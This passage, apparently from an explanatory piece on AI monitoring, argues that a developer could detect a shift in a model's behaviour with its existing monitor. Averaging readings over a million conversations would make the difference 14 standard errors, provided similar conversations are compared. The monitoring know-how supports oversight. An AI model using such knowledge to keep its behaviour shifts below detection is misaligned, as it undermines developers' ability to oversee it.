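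But averaged over a million conversations with each model, the same readings would differ by 14 standard errors. A developer could therefore catch the shift with its existing monitor by keeping every reading and comparing the averages. It would have to compare similar conversations, since a change in what users ask about could also move the average.
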